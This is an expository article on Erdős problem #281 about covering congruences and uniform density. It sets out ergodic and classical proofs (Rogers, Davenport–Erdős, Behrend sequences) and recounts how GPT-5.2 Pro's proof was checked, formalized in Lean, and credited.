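To apply Furstenberg's correspondence principle directly to #281, we can treat the choice a as a moving point. At each step we subtract 1 from every class, so after m steps the class aᵢ mod nᵢ becomes aᵢ − m mod nᵢ. Let E be the set of choices in which no class contains 0. The integer m lies in U(a) exactly when the choice is in E after m steps, so the density of U(a) is the frequency of visits to E.

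The principle replaces these frequencies with a measure that the motion preserves. For a set that depends on only finitely many classes, the measure equals the frequency of visits. For example, the set Eₖ of choices in which none of the first k classes contains 0 has measure d(Uₖ(a)). The sets Eₖ decrease to E, so the measure of E is the limit of these densities, which is μ(C(a)).

In Furstenberg's proof of Szemerédi's theorem, a progression of a given length imposes only finitely many conditions, so proving with the measure that such progressions exist also proves that the original set of integers contains them. In #281, E imposes a condition on every class, so a moving choice can fail to visit E even if E has large measure, as the choice i mod 4ⁱ does. Getting back to the integers requires a different starting choice, which Birkhoff's theorem, Fatou's lemma or the maximal inequality can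 each supply. This is probably what Tao had in mind when he described the proof as relying on Birkhoff's theorem more than such arguments usually do.

In the problem's forum thread, Tao suggested that the choice of tools was one reason the problem had stayed open. Erdős and Graham surely knew of Birkhoff's theorem and the maximal inequality, but would not instinctively have used either on a problem like this. Covering congruences, which they knew well, looked relevant but were not, so the problem may have seemed harder to them than it was. Tao thought a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory could have solved it, but would still have had to work out how to translate it.

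Judging from the averaging argument, the main obstacle seems to have been translating the problem to the profinite integers. After that, the zero-measure claim needs only a standard lemma from a first course in measure theory.

### Which families of choices work

The proof applies the hypothesis only to choices that it constructs by shifting and taking limits, so it gives a more general result. Suppose a family of choices contains every limit of its members, and shifting all the classes of a member by the same integer gives another member. If every choice in the family leaves density 0, then for every ε > 0 there is a single k such that the first k classes of every member leave density below ε. The proof on the circle works unchanged, because the choices a, b(J) and b all belong to the family. Problem #281 is the case where the family consists of all choices.

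Neither property can be dropped. The family whose only member is the choice i mod 4ⁱ contains its limits but is not closed under shifts. That choice leaves no positive integers, but its finite-stage densities stay above 2/3. If we add all its shifts by ordinary integers, the family becomes closed under those shifts but no longer contains its limits. Every member still leaves density 0, and the finite-stage densities are the same as before. The shifts by 1, 5, 21, 85, … converge to the shift by the profinite integer z from above, and that shift leaves a density of about 0.668.

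### Removing several classes for each modulus

The same proof also works when we remove a whole pattern of classes for each modulus. For every i, fix a set Rᵢ of remainders modulo nᵢ. A choice a now shifts each pattern by aᵢ, so it removes every integer that is congruent to aᵢ + r modulo nᵢ for some r in Rᵢ. Problem #281 is the case where every Rᵢ contains only 0. The extended statement is:

- if the uncovered set has density 0 for every choice of the shifts aᵢ, then for every ε > 0 there is one k such that, for every choice, the first k patterns leave density below ε.

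Each modulus still has only nᵢ options, so limits of choices exist. The finite-stage sets are still periodic, and shifting the integers by x still replaces aᵢ with aᵢ − x. The patterns can differ from one modulus to the next, but we must fix them in advance.

For example, let the moduli be the primes and let every Rᵢ be {0, 2}. If all the shifts are 0, this removes m whenever a prime divides m or m − 2, as in the sieve for twin primes. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 leave density (1/2)(1/3)(3/5)(5/7) = 1/14, whatever the shifts are.

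The counterexample from the Hacker News discussion, which removes the remainders below 2ⁿ modulo 6ⁿ for every n, also fits this setting. The uniform conclusion fails for these patterns, so the extended statement implies that some other choice of shifts does not leave density 0. One such choice starts each block of remainders at 6ⁿ/2. The patterns then remove 3 and 4 modulo 6, 18 to 21 modulo 36, 108 to 115 modulo 216, and so on. Up to N, the n-th pattern removes nothing if 6ⁿ/2 is above N, and at most N/3ⁿ + 2ⁿ/2 integers otherwise. The terms N/3ⁿ add up to less than N/2, and the terms 2ⁿ/2 add up to at most (2N)^0.39, which is negligible next to N. The uncovered set therefore has lower density at least 1/2.

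Rogers's theorem, that the zero choice leaves the largest density at every stage, does not extend to patterns. Take R₁ = {0, 1} modulo 4 and R₂ = {0, 3} modulo 8. With both shifts equal to 0, the patterns remove 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 modulo 8 and leave density 3/8. If we shift R₂ by 1, it becomes {1, 4}, which R₁ already removes, so the density left is 1/2.

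## The older proof from theorems of Davenport, Erdős and Rogers

Rogers's theorem does hold for single classes, and it reduces #281 to a question about the zero choice. Davenport and Erdős answered that question in 1936, 44 years before Erdős and Graham posed the problem.

### The worst choice is zero

In the terms of #281, Rogers's theorem is:

- for any finite list of moduli, no choice of classes leaves a larger density uncovered than the zero choice.

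So Mₖ, the largest density that any choice leaves at stage k, is d(Uₖ(0)). For example, with the moduli 4 and 6, the zero choice leaves 2/3, and we found above that no choice leaves more.

The case of two moduli is easy. As Kucheriaviy notes, two congruence classes are either disjoint or intersect in a single class modulo the least common multiple. When both residues are zero, the classes always intersect, so they cover as little as possible. With three or more moduli, the intersections can themselves overlap, and it is no longer obvious which choice of residues covers the least.

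The proof changes the classes one prime at a time. Let L be the least common multiple of the moduli, so we only need to count remainders modulo L. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a class a mod n amounts to separate conditions, one for each prime p that divides n. The condition at p is that the integer is congruent to a modulo the highest power of p dividing n. For example, an integer is 5 mod 6 exactly when it is odd and 2 mod 3.

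For a given prime p, we replace each class's condition modulo a power of p with divisibility by that power, and leave the conditions at the other primes unchanged. We claim that the new classes cover no more than the old ones.

To check this, we sort the remainders modulo L into groups whose members agree at every prime except p. If pᵉ is the highest power of p dividing L, each group has pᵉ members, one for each remainder modulo pᵉ. Some classes miss a given group entirely because a condition at another prime fails, and they still miss it after the change. Every other class covers the part of the group that lies in one residue class modulo some power pʲ (if p does not divide the modulus, j = 0 and the class covers the whole group).

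Before the change, these parts together cover at least as much as the largest of them. After it, each part consists of the multiples of some power of p. These sets are nested (for example, every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4), so together they cover exactly as much as the largest. The change does not affect the size of any part, so no group ends up with more covered members than before.

Doing this for every prime that divides L turns any choice into the zero choice, and the uncovered density never falls on the way. Here is an example with the moduli 4, 6 and 9, where L is 36:

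| | Classes | Uncovered remainders modulo 36 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 mod 4, 5 mod 6, 1 mod 9 | 18 |
| After the prime 2 | 0 mod 4, 2 mod 6, 1 mod 9 | 21 |
| After the prime 3 | 0 mod 4, 0 mod 6, 0 mod 9 | 22 |

The proof depends on the nesting. Kucheriaviy gives an example without it, using lines in a finite plane instead of residue classes. The plane has nine points, whose coordinates are remainders modulo 3, and every line has three points. Three different lines through the origin cover seven points. If we shift one of them off the origin, the lines form a triangle and cover only six, so the zero choice does not cover the fewest points here. Residue classes cannot form a triangle like this, because if every two of them overlap, they all share an integer.

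### What Davenport and Erdős proved

By Rogers's theorem, the uniform conclusion of #281 is equivalent to d(Uₖ(0)) tending to 0. The hypothesis implies that U(0) has density 0. The remaining step is to deduce from this that the densities of the finite-stage sets Uₖ(0) tend to 0, which is DeepSeek's limit step for the zero choice.

These finite-stage densities never increase, so they have a limit, c. Davenport and Erdős proved that the lower density of the set of multiples is 1 − c. Equivalently:

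- the upper density of U(0) is c.

Half of this is easy, because U(0) lies inside every Uₖ(0) and so has upper density at most c. The other half is false for some choices of congruence classes, such as i mod 4ⁱ, so its proof has to use a property specific to multiples.

The tail estimate used above for the squares of primes does not help with #281, because it needs a finite reciprocal sum.

### A proof with weights

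For s > 1, we give each positive integer m the weight m^(−s)/ζ(s), where ζ(s) = 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + … . The weights add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and draw m at random. As s falls towards 1, ζ(s) tends to infinity, so the weight of each integer tends to 0.

The multiples of n are n, 2n, 3n, …, and the weight of kn is n^(−s) times the weight of k. The weights of all positive integers sum to 1, so the multiples of n have total weight n^(−s). In particular, a prime power pʲ divides m with probability p^(−js). These probabilities multiply for powers of different primes, so the exponents of the primes in m are independent.

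As s falls to 1, p^(−js) rises to p^(−j), the ordinary density of the multiples of pʲ, so the exponents tend to get larger. To make this precise, we draw m for all values of s at once. For every prime p, we pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and let the exponent of p be the largest j for which p^(−js) is at least u. This gives the right probabilities for each s, and lowering s can only raise the exponents.

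Whether one of the first k moduli divides m depends only on the exponents of finitely many primes in m, and a modulus that divides m still divides it if those exponents increase. So the probability that m lies in Uₖ(0) can only fall as s falls. At s = 1 these exponents have the same distribution as in the ordinary integers, so the probability is d(Uₖ(0)). Hence for every s above 1, the weight of Uₖ(0) is at least d(Uₖ(0)), which is at least c.

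For instance, with the moduli 4 and 6, the multiples have weight 4^(−s) + 6^(−s) − 12^(−s). This is 0.083 at s = 2, 0.169 at s = 1.5, 0.292 at s = 1.1 and 1/3 at s = 1. It is not obvious from the formula that the weight always rises as s decreases toward 1, since the subtracted term rises too.

The weights are countably additive, like Haar measure. So for fixed s, the weight of U(0) is the limit of the weights of the sets Uₖ(0) and is also at least c. For the squares of the primes, U(0) consists of the squarefree numbers, whose weight is 1/ζ(2s). This is about 0.924 at s = 2 and 0.832 at s = 1.5, and it tends to c = 6/π² ≈ 0.608 as s tends to 1.

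All that remains is to get from weights back to ordinary shares. Since m^(−s) is the sum of N^(−s) − (N + 1)^(−s) over all N ≥ m, the weight of any set is an average of its shares in 1, …, N, where N has the coefficient

N·(N^(−s) − (N + 1)^(−s))/ζ(s).

These coefficients add up to 1, and each tends to 0 as s falls to 1. Suppose the upper density of U(0) were below c. Then for some δ > 0 and some N₀, the share of U(0) in 1, …, N would be below c − δ for all N ≥ N₀. The total coefficient of the finitely many N below N₀ tends to 0, so the average would drop below c for s close enough to 1. But the weight of U(0) is at least c for every s, so the upper density of U(0) must be c.

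Like the proof by Fatou's lemma, this one uses averaging to find a large share, but it averages over the length N instead of the starting point, so the classes don't need to be shifted. However, it works only for special choices of classes, because the weights favour small integers. At s = 2, the class 0 mod 4 has weight 1/16, while 1 mod 4 has weight 0.65, mostly from the number 1. For the choice i mod 4ⁱ, the classes together have weight 1 at every s, although their finite-stage densities never exceed 1/3.

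### The original proofs

The proof with weights is close to the one Davenport and Erdős gave in *On sequences of positive integers* (1936). They also divided a sum over the multiples by ζ(s) and showed that the quotient can only rise as s falls, but they used calculus instead of random exponents. They used the fact that if none of the first k moduli divides m, then none of them divides any divisor of m.

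Let θ(m) be 1 if one of the first k moduli divides m, and 0 otherwise. Let Λ(m) be log p if m is a positive power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The values of Λ at the divisors of m add up to log m, so the sum of θ(d)·Λ(m/d) over the divisors d of m is at most θ(m)·log m. If θ(m) is 0, both sides are 0. Multiplying by m^(−s) and summing over all m gives an inequality between derivatives, which implies that the weight of the multiples never increases with s.

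The 1936 paper then finishes the proof for the lower density with the same kind of averaging. It needs a deeper result, a Tauberian theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, only to show that the set of multiples also has logarithmic density 1 − c.

Davenport and Erdős used logarithmic density to prove that every sequence of integers with positive upper logarithmic density contains an infinite chain in which each member divides the next. By their result on the density of multiples, for large enough r, the integers that are multiples of some member of the sequence but of none of the first r have a logarithmic density smaller than the sequence's upper logarithmic density. So for at least one of the first r members, the set of its multiples in the sequence has positive upper logarithmic density. That member starts the chain, and the same argument applied to those multiples continues it.

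In 1951 Davenport and Erdős published a second proof under the same title because they found the original "somewhat indirect". The new proof avoids both ζ(s) and the Tauberian theorem. It starts with the integers whose prime factors are all among the first k primes. The reciprocals of these integers have a finite sum, and Bₖ is the fraction of that sum that comes from multiples of the moduli. Bₖ equals the ordinary density of the integers divisible by at least one modulus whose prime factors are all among the first k primes. If the moduli are the products of two primes and k = 4, there are ten such moduli, from 4 to 49, and Bₖ is about 0.503.

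As k grows, Bₖ rises to 1 − c. It remains to bound the multiples that these moduli miss. Davenport and Erdős use the fact that all prime factors of an integer up to x are at most x to show that the reciprocals of the missed multiples up to x sum to at most a constant times (1 − c − Bₖ)·log x. After division by log x, this bound tends to 0 as k grows.

They also remark that logarithmic density is about the best one can hope for. If each integer m has weight m^(−α), for some fixed α below 1, instead of 1/m, Besicovitch's construction again produces a set of multiples with no density. According to Tenenbaum, Erdős later showed that constructions of this type are essentially the only obstacle to an ordinary density. The set of multiples has an ordinary density exactly when the integers n whose smallest divisor among the moduli lies between n^(1−ε) and n have an upper density that tends to 0 with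 ε. This condition fails in Besicovitch's example because too many integers have no divisor among the moduli except themselves.

### Putting the two theorems together

U(0) has density 0 by the hypothesis for the zero choice, so d(Uₖ(0)) tends to 0 by the theorem of Davenport and Erdős. Rogers's theorem gives d(Uₖ(a)) ≤ d(Uₖ(0)) for every choice a, so any k with d(Uₖ(0)) < ε also has d(Uₖ(a)) < ε for every a, which proves #281.

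The theorem of Davenport and Erdős replaces the zero-measure claim in GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, because it shows that for the zero choice the upper density of U(0) equals μ(C(0)), with no shift. Rogers's theorem replaces the compactness argument, because it identifies the choice whose uncovered density takes longest to fall below ε.

### The hypothesis in terms of multiples

This proof uses the hypothesis only for the zero choice, so it needs only that the moduli form a Behrend sequence, one whose multiples have density 1. Ruzsa and Tenenbaum note that Hall defined the term formally in 1990, but that Erdős had been using the idea for half a century. The following three statements are therefore equivalent:

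- the moduli form a Behrend sequence;
- every choice of classes leaves density 0, which is the hypothesis of #281;
- for every ε > 0 there is one k for which the first k classes of every choice leave density below ε.

The third statement implies the second by the easy direction of the problem. The second implies the first because we can choose every residue to be zero. The first implies the third by the two theorems.

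The share of integers up to N left by the zero choice must tend to 0 as N grows, and coming close to 0 for infinitely many N is not enough. Some sequences of moduli have multiples with upper density 1 but lower density at most 1/2, so the zero choice leaves almost no integers up to some N and at least about half up to others. Such moduli do not form a Behrend sequence, and the uniform conclusion fails for them.

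The equivalence turns known facts about Behrend sequences into facts about all choices of classes. For example, *ℬ-free sets and dynamics* (2015) records that if we split a Behrend sequence into two parts, at least one part is a Behrend sequence. This is because an integer that avoids every modulus in one part tends to have small prime exponents, which makes it more likely to avoid the other part too. So the density of integers that avoid both parts is at least the product of the densities for each part. If both of those densities stay above a positive bound at every stage, their product does too.

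A finite set of moduli is never a Behrend sequence, so a sequence that satisfies the hypothesis of #281 still satisfies it after losing finitely many moduli. But the number of classes needed for a given ε can rise a lot, as it did for the primes above 1,000.

*Dynamics of ℬ-free systems generated by Behrend sets. I* (2022) gives more examples. For any fixed r, the products of exactly r primes form a Behrend sequence, because the integers not divisible by any of them have fewer than r prime factors, and such integers have density 0. So the products of exactly ten primes satisfy the uniform conclusion, although the smallest is 1,024.

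The same paper proves that if the moduli form a Behrend sequence, so do the products of two different moduli. Choose a finite set S of the moduli whose multiples include all but a small proportion of integers. Only finitely many primes q divide a member of S. For each q, the moduli divisible by q are not a Behrend sequence, because all their multiples are multiples of q. By the fact about splitting, we can remove these moduli for each q in turn and still have a Behrend sequence. Its members are all coprime to those of S, and we can choose a finite set S′ of them whose multiples also include all but a small proportion of integers. Almost every integer is then a multiple of some n in S and some n′ in S′, and since these are coprime, it is a multiple of nn′.

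### Reading off k

The compactness argument proves that a suitable k exists but gives no way to find it. Rogers's theorem shows that the smallest suitable k is the first for which the integers divisible by none of n₁, …, nₖ have density below ε.

Take the products of two primes again. As k goes from 1 to 10, the zero choice leaves the densities

0.75, 0.667, 0.611, 0.578, 0.559, 0.537, 0.524, 0.513, 0.5001, 0.492.

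For ε = 1/2, the smallest k that works for every choice is therefore 10. With nine moduli, the density left can still exceed 1/2, by less than 0.0001. Without Rogers's theorem, one would have to compare the densities left by all of the about 136 billion choices of classes for the ten moduli from 4 to 26.

This also gives an explicit bound on N. We saw that, for every choice of classes, the share of 1, …, N left uncovered is at most Mₖ(1 + L/N), where L is the least common multiple of the first k moduli. For k = 10, L is 900,900 and M₁₀ is about 0.4921. So once N is above 57 million, every choice leaves less than half of the integers from 1 to N uncovered.

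For a Behrend sequence, we can always find k by computing these densities in turn until one falls below ε, but for any other sequence this search may never end.

### An unpublished theorem

C. A. Rogers never published his theorem. He told Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth about it, and they printed it on pages 242 to 244 of their book *Sequences* (1966) and noted in a footnote that it was unpublished. They used it mainly to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős.

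Few people noticed the theorem, and in January 2026 Tao could find only three papers that cite it. The earliest is a 1996 paper by Lewis, apparently *Infinite covering systems of congruences which don't exist*, which rules out certain infinite systems that cover every integer exactly once. The second is the 2007 paper by Filaseta and colleagues. Its five authors were experts on covering systems, but they learned of the theorem only from Tenenbaum, whom they thank for this in their acknowledgements. The third is a 2008 paper by Ford, one of the five.

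Tao's list omitted *Covering systems with the sum of the reciprocals of the moduli close to 1* (2024), which cites the same page of the book for a step that replaces arbitrary residue classes with the multiples of the same moduli. Simpson proved his equivalent result independently of Rogers, in a 1986 paper on exact coverings.

*Sequences* also contains the theorem of Davenport and Erdős, so both halves of the older proof were in one book 14 years before the problem appeared. Tao thought it conceivable that Erdős did not recall Rogers's theorem when he and Graham wrote their survey. The wording of the problem fits this guess. Someone who remembered the theorem would have had little reason to ask about a bound for all choices of classes at once, or to assume density 0 for every choice when the zero choice is enough.

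A contributor called KoishiChan pointed out the connection only after GPT-5.2 Pro's proof. Tao then set out the theorem and a short proof in a blog post, *Rogers' theorem on sieving*, on 19 January 2026. In his formulation, shifting subgroups of a finite cyclic group never makes their union smaller.

In a paper that grew out of that post, Kucheriaviy studies which other number systems have the same property. The paper considers orders, which are rings of algebraic numbers such as the ordinary integers or the numbers x + 2yi with x and y integers. Ideals take the place of the multiples of n, and an order has the property exactly when every nonzero ideal factors uniquely into prime ideals. Unique factorization fails for the numbers x + 2yi, and Kucheriaviy finds three ideals among them that behave like the lines in the finite plane. Together they contain half of the ring, but only three eighths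 of it after one of them is shifted by 2.

One step in Kucheriaviy's paper is wrong as written. The paper combines the results for different primes by multiplying the sizes of the unions at each prime. For the moduli 2 and 3, this would mean that the multiples cover all six remainders modulo 6, but they cover only four. The argument above repairs this step by changing one prime at a time and holding the others fixed, so the theorem is still true.

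## How the proof was produced, checked and credited

### From Somani's prompt to Tenenbaum's reply

Somani gave #281 to GPT-5.2 Pro on 17 January 2026, according to Okonkwo. KoishiChan had found the older proof by the 19th, when Tao wrote about it on his blog. People on the forum already had reason to be wary of such announcements. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price spent December giving batches of Erdős problems to language models. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to #333, which the two believed to be the first that a model had found entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. On 4 January the pair had a solution to #728, a question about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

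Somani gave GPT-5.2 Pro a prompt containing the problem. The model worked on it for about 41 minutes without hints or corrections, and its first reply was the complete proof. Somani posted the proof in the problem's forum thread and announced it on X, adding that no prior solution had been found. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* cites an 18 January post in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman shared the news.

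Tao read the proof and called it "very nice". He thought earlier generations of language models would almost certainly have made mistakes with the limits and quantifiers. DeepSeek's proof, which swaps two limits, suggests that models could still make such mistakes in January 2026.

Some of the other checks are weaker evidence. Okonkwo reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the proof correct, but Opus had judged DeepSeek's false proof equivalent to the correct one, so a model's approval was weak evidence. GPT-5.2 Pro's own recheck led only to the exchange about Fatou's lemma described above. Tao's translation of the proof into combinatorial language is much better evidence, because he had to derive the result again with a different tool.

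Tao also keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. He first placed #281 in Section 1, for AI solutions to problems with no known earlier solution, and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" to date. After KoishiChan pointed to the older theorems, Tao followed up the references, agreed that they settle the problem, and moved #281 to Section 2, for AI solutions to problems already solved in the literature. He added that the new proof was still "rather different from the literature proof".

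Erdős's own 1936 theorem nearly answers the question, so it remained odd that he had asked it. Tao wrote to Tenenbaum, who had long known of Rogers's theorem. Tenenbaum agreed that Erdős's theorem and Rogers's together resolve the problem immediately, and guessed that the problem's wording had changed at some point. According to Okonkwo, no other version is known.

It is also hard to see what the original wording could have been. If the hypothesis were weakened in the most natural way, so that only one choice of classes, or almost every choice, had to leave density 0, the even numbers would give a quick negative answer, as we saw above. Tao's own guess, that Erdős did not have Rogers's theorem in mind in 1980, requires no change in the wording.

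### The proof in Lean

Two AI systems, Aristotle from the startup Harmonic and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, later helped produce a proof of #281 in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from definitions, axioms and results already proved. DeepSeek's proof could not pass this check, because it infers the density of U(a) from the densities of the sets Uₖ(a), and no valid rule allows that step. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so readers don't have to trust Aristotle or Gemini.

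A Lean file can still look like a proof without being one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list several ways this can happen that they had to guard against when testing AI systems (Thomas Bloom runs the Erdős Problems website). A file can contain a placeholder where a proof should be, add the desired result as an axiom, switch off the kernel's check, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. They used a program called Comparator, which runs the whole file through the kernel again, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and requires the statement to match a trusted copy exactly. Readers then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

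None of this shows that the trusted copy states the problem correctly. A theorem in Lean gives its name, the objects it is about and the hypotheses, then a colon, the conclusion and the proof. Hypotheses can also come after the colon, joined to the conclusion by an arrow. For #281, the object is the sequence of moduli. The hypotheses are that the moduli are increasing and greater than 1, and that U(a) has density 0 for every choice a. The conclusion is the uniform one, with "there is a k" before "for every choice a". A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, which is by far the longest part, but has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

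A small error in the statement can make the theorem much easier to prove. If the hypothesis required U(a) to be empty for every choice, rather than to have density 0, no sequence of moduli would satisfy it, because the zero choice always leaves the number 1 uncovered. Any conclusion would then follow, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. If the two phrases in the conclusion were swapped, the zero-measure claim would prove the theorem without the compactness argument.

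The definition of density also needs care, because a function in Lean must return a value for every input, including a set that has no density. If that value were 0, the hypothesis would be weaker than intended, because it would allow choices for which U(a) has no density. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof would still work, since Birkhoff's theorem produces a set that has positive density. The older proof would fail because it uses only the zero choice. For Besicovitch's moduli, that choice leaves a set with no density, and the uniform conclusion does not hold.

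Such problems occur in practice. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine and found that they came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In #741, one of the other three, the kind of "density" is not specified. The agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the one with upper density, but the version with lower density is still open.

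Rute, Buzzard and Bloom (2025) discussed an AI proof of #124 on the Lean community's forum. Bloom confirmed that it correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source, but the problem turned out to be very easy, and Bloom doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously before.

Proofs in ordinary language have the same weakness. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia put forward some answers as possibly correct, and the researchers were able to grade 200 of them. Of these, 63 were correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. For #75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the paper's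 own formulation was flawed.

This risk seems small for #281, because Tao and others read the problem in ordinary language and agreed on its meaning, and the older theorems give the same answer to the same question. But if Tenenbaum is right that the wording changed, a Lean proof cannot show it.

### Whether the result was new

Once Tao had checked the proof, its correctness was no longer in serious doubt. But people still disagreed about whether GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an open problem.

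The case for saying so is that nobody had published a solution to #281 and the model's proof uses neither Rogers's theorem nor the theorem of Davenport and Erdős. According to Okonkwo, Tao regarded the model's proof and the proof from those theorems as different, with some conceptual overlap. The mathematics supports this because, as we saw above, the model's approach also works when each modulus removes a fixed pattern of several classes, where Rogers's theorem is false.

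The case against is that the answer follows in a few lines from two theorems that had been in print since 1966. On this view, the problem was open only because nobody had looked in the right place. Tao's rule of thumb is that if Erdős stated a problem only once and there is little sign of later work on it, it was probably neglected and is likely to be easy. Problem #281 seems to fit. Feng and colleagues think this is why AI solutions to Erdős problems so often duplicate older work, which they say is very unusual for results by humans. Many of the solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a human had found them. In one example they give, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had asked the question.

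Feng and colleagues name #281 among the AI results that proved redundant with the literature, but also include it in a table of autonomous AI solutions that they say excludes rediscoveries. The inconsistency is understandable, because it isn't obvious whether a problem counts as solved when published theorems imply the answer but nobody has drawn the conclusion. Aletheia's solution to another problem, #652, immediately reduced it to published results, and the team still counted the solution as new. By that standard, #281 was open until January 2026.

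The answer was easy to get from the literature for someone who had both theorems in mind, but hardly anyone did.

A third possibility is that the model was recalling a proof from its training data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* mentions that earlier proofs may have influenced its answer. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution, and possibly without any sign of doing so. Some cases look suspicious. Aletheia and the combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle each found a simple counterexample that settles #397, which later turned out to be a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, also stresses that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to #205, #401, #728 and #729 closely follow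 earlier human arguments. The last three seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

The model is unlikely to have recalled the older proof of #281, which is shorter and uses different ideas. As far as Tao could tell, Rogers's theorem was also not available online, which he thought might explain why AI tools missed it. Nobody has found an ergodic proof of the same statement that the model could have seen. The closest results found so far are general ones, such as Moody's theorem on model sets, that do not mention covering congruences.

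Recall is hard to rule out completely. People outside OpenAI cannot search GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, and a search for matching text would miss an argument the model had reworded. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning on the problems where it had rediscovered a known solution. They saw no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the literature, but could not rule out that it had picked up the idea indirectly.

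Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it has seen. At the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a human did it. On the available evidence, the proof of #281 is much closer to the second. Birkhoff's theorem, Haar measure and Dini's theorem are all standard, and the model seems to have contributed the idea of using them on this problem.

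### Successes and failures

One success does not show how often such attempts work. Tao (2026) warned about this on the social network Mastodon the day Somani used the model, in a post about open problems in general that did not mention #281. He wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to report it, and that if they do, the report is less likely to spread. He recommended a new database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. For the Erdős problems, he put the true success rate at "a percentage point or two".

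With more than 600 problems open, that would still mean roughly 6 to 12 solutions, which Tao considered an impressive number. But they were mostly among the easier problems, and he saw no sign yet that the median Erdős problem was within reach. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that already existed.

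Aletheia's results are in line with Tao's estimate. It gave meaningful answers to 13 of 700 problems, or just under 2 per cent. Eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature, which leaves five apparently new solutions (0.7 per cent), some of them only partial. The website still listed #281 as open at the time, so Aletheia presumably tried it, but it is not among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it about six weeks later.

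In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao described flaws in most of the evidence on AI and open problems. As Adamczewski and Bloom summarize it, failures go unreported, the costs are often unknown, it is unclear how much humans helped, and a solution may already be in the literature. The evidence for #281 is better on cost and human help, since the proof came from one prompt and one run. Whether the literature already contained the solution is disputed, as discussed above. The main gap is that we don't know how many other problems people had given to GPT-5.2 Pro, or how often it had failed on this one, so we cannot turn Somani's result into a success rate.

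Adamczewski and Bloom designed a controlled test to fill this gap. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, choosing those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Solving any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human did it. Each AI model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, and no human help or internet access. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

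Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved #74, on infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, for $218, and proved #126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247. The whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution including the failures.

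Further attempts with bigger budgets and different settings brought the total to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the three additions was #1, which Erdős posed in 1931, at 18, and called perhaps his first serious problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts. It succeeded in all six attempts at #74 and all four at #126, but in none of 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. It therefore seems that a few of the problems were within its reach and most were not, rather than that it had the same small chance of solving each one.

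The 3 per cent is not directly comparable with Tao's earlier 1 to 2 per cent. Tao's figure covered the whole catalogue, where most of the successes were on easy problems, which Bloom deliberately excluded. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

Requiring a Lean proof also lowers the score, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in the plane, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

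The unit distance conjecture was also a far harder problem than #281. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as writing that if a human had submitted the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.
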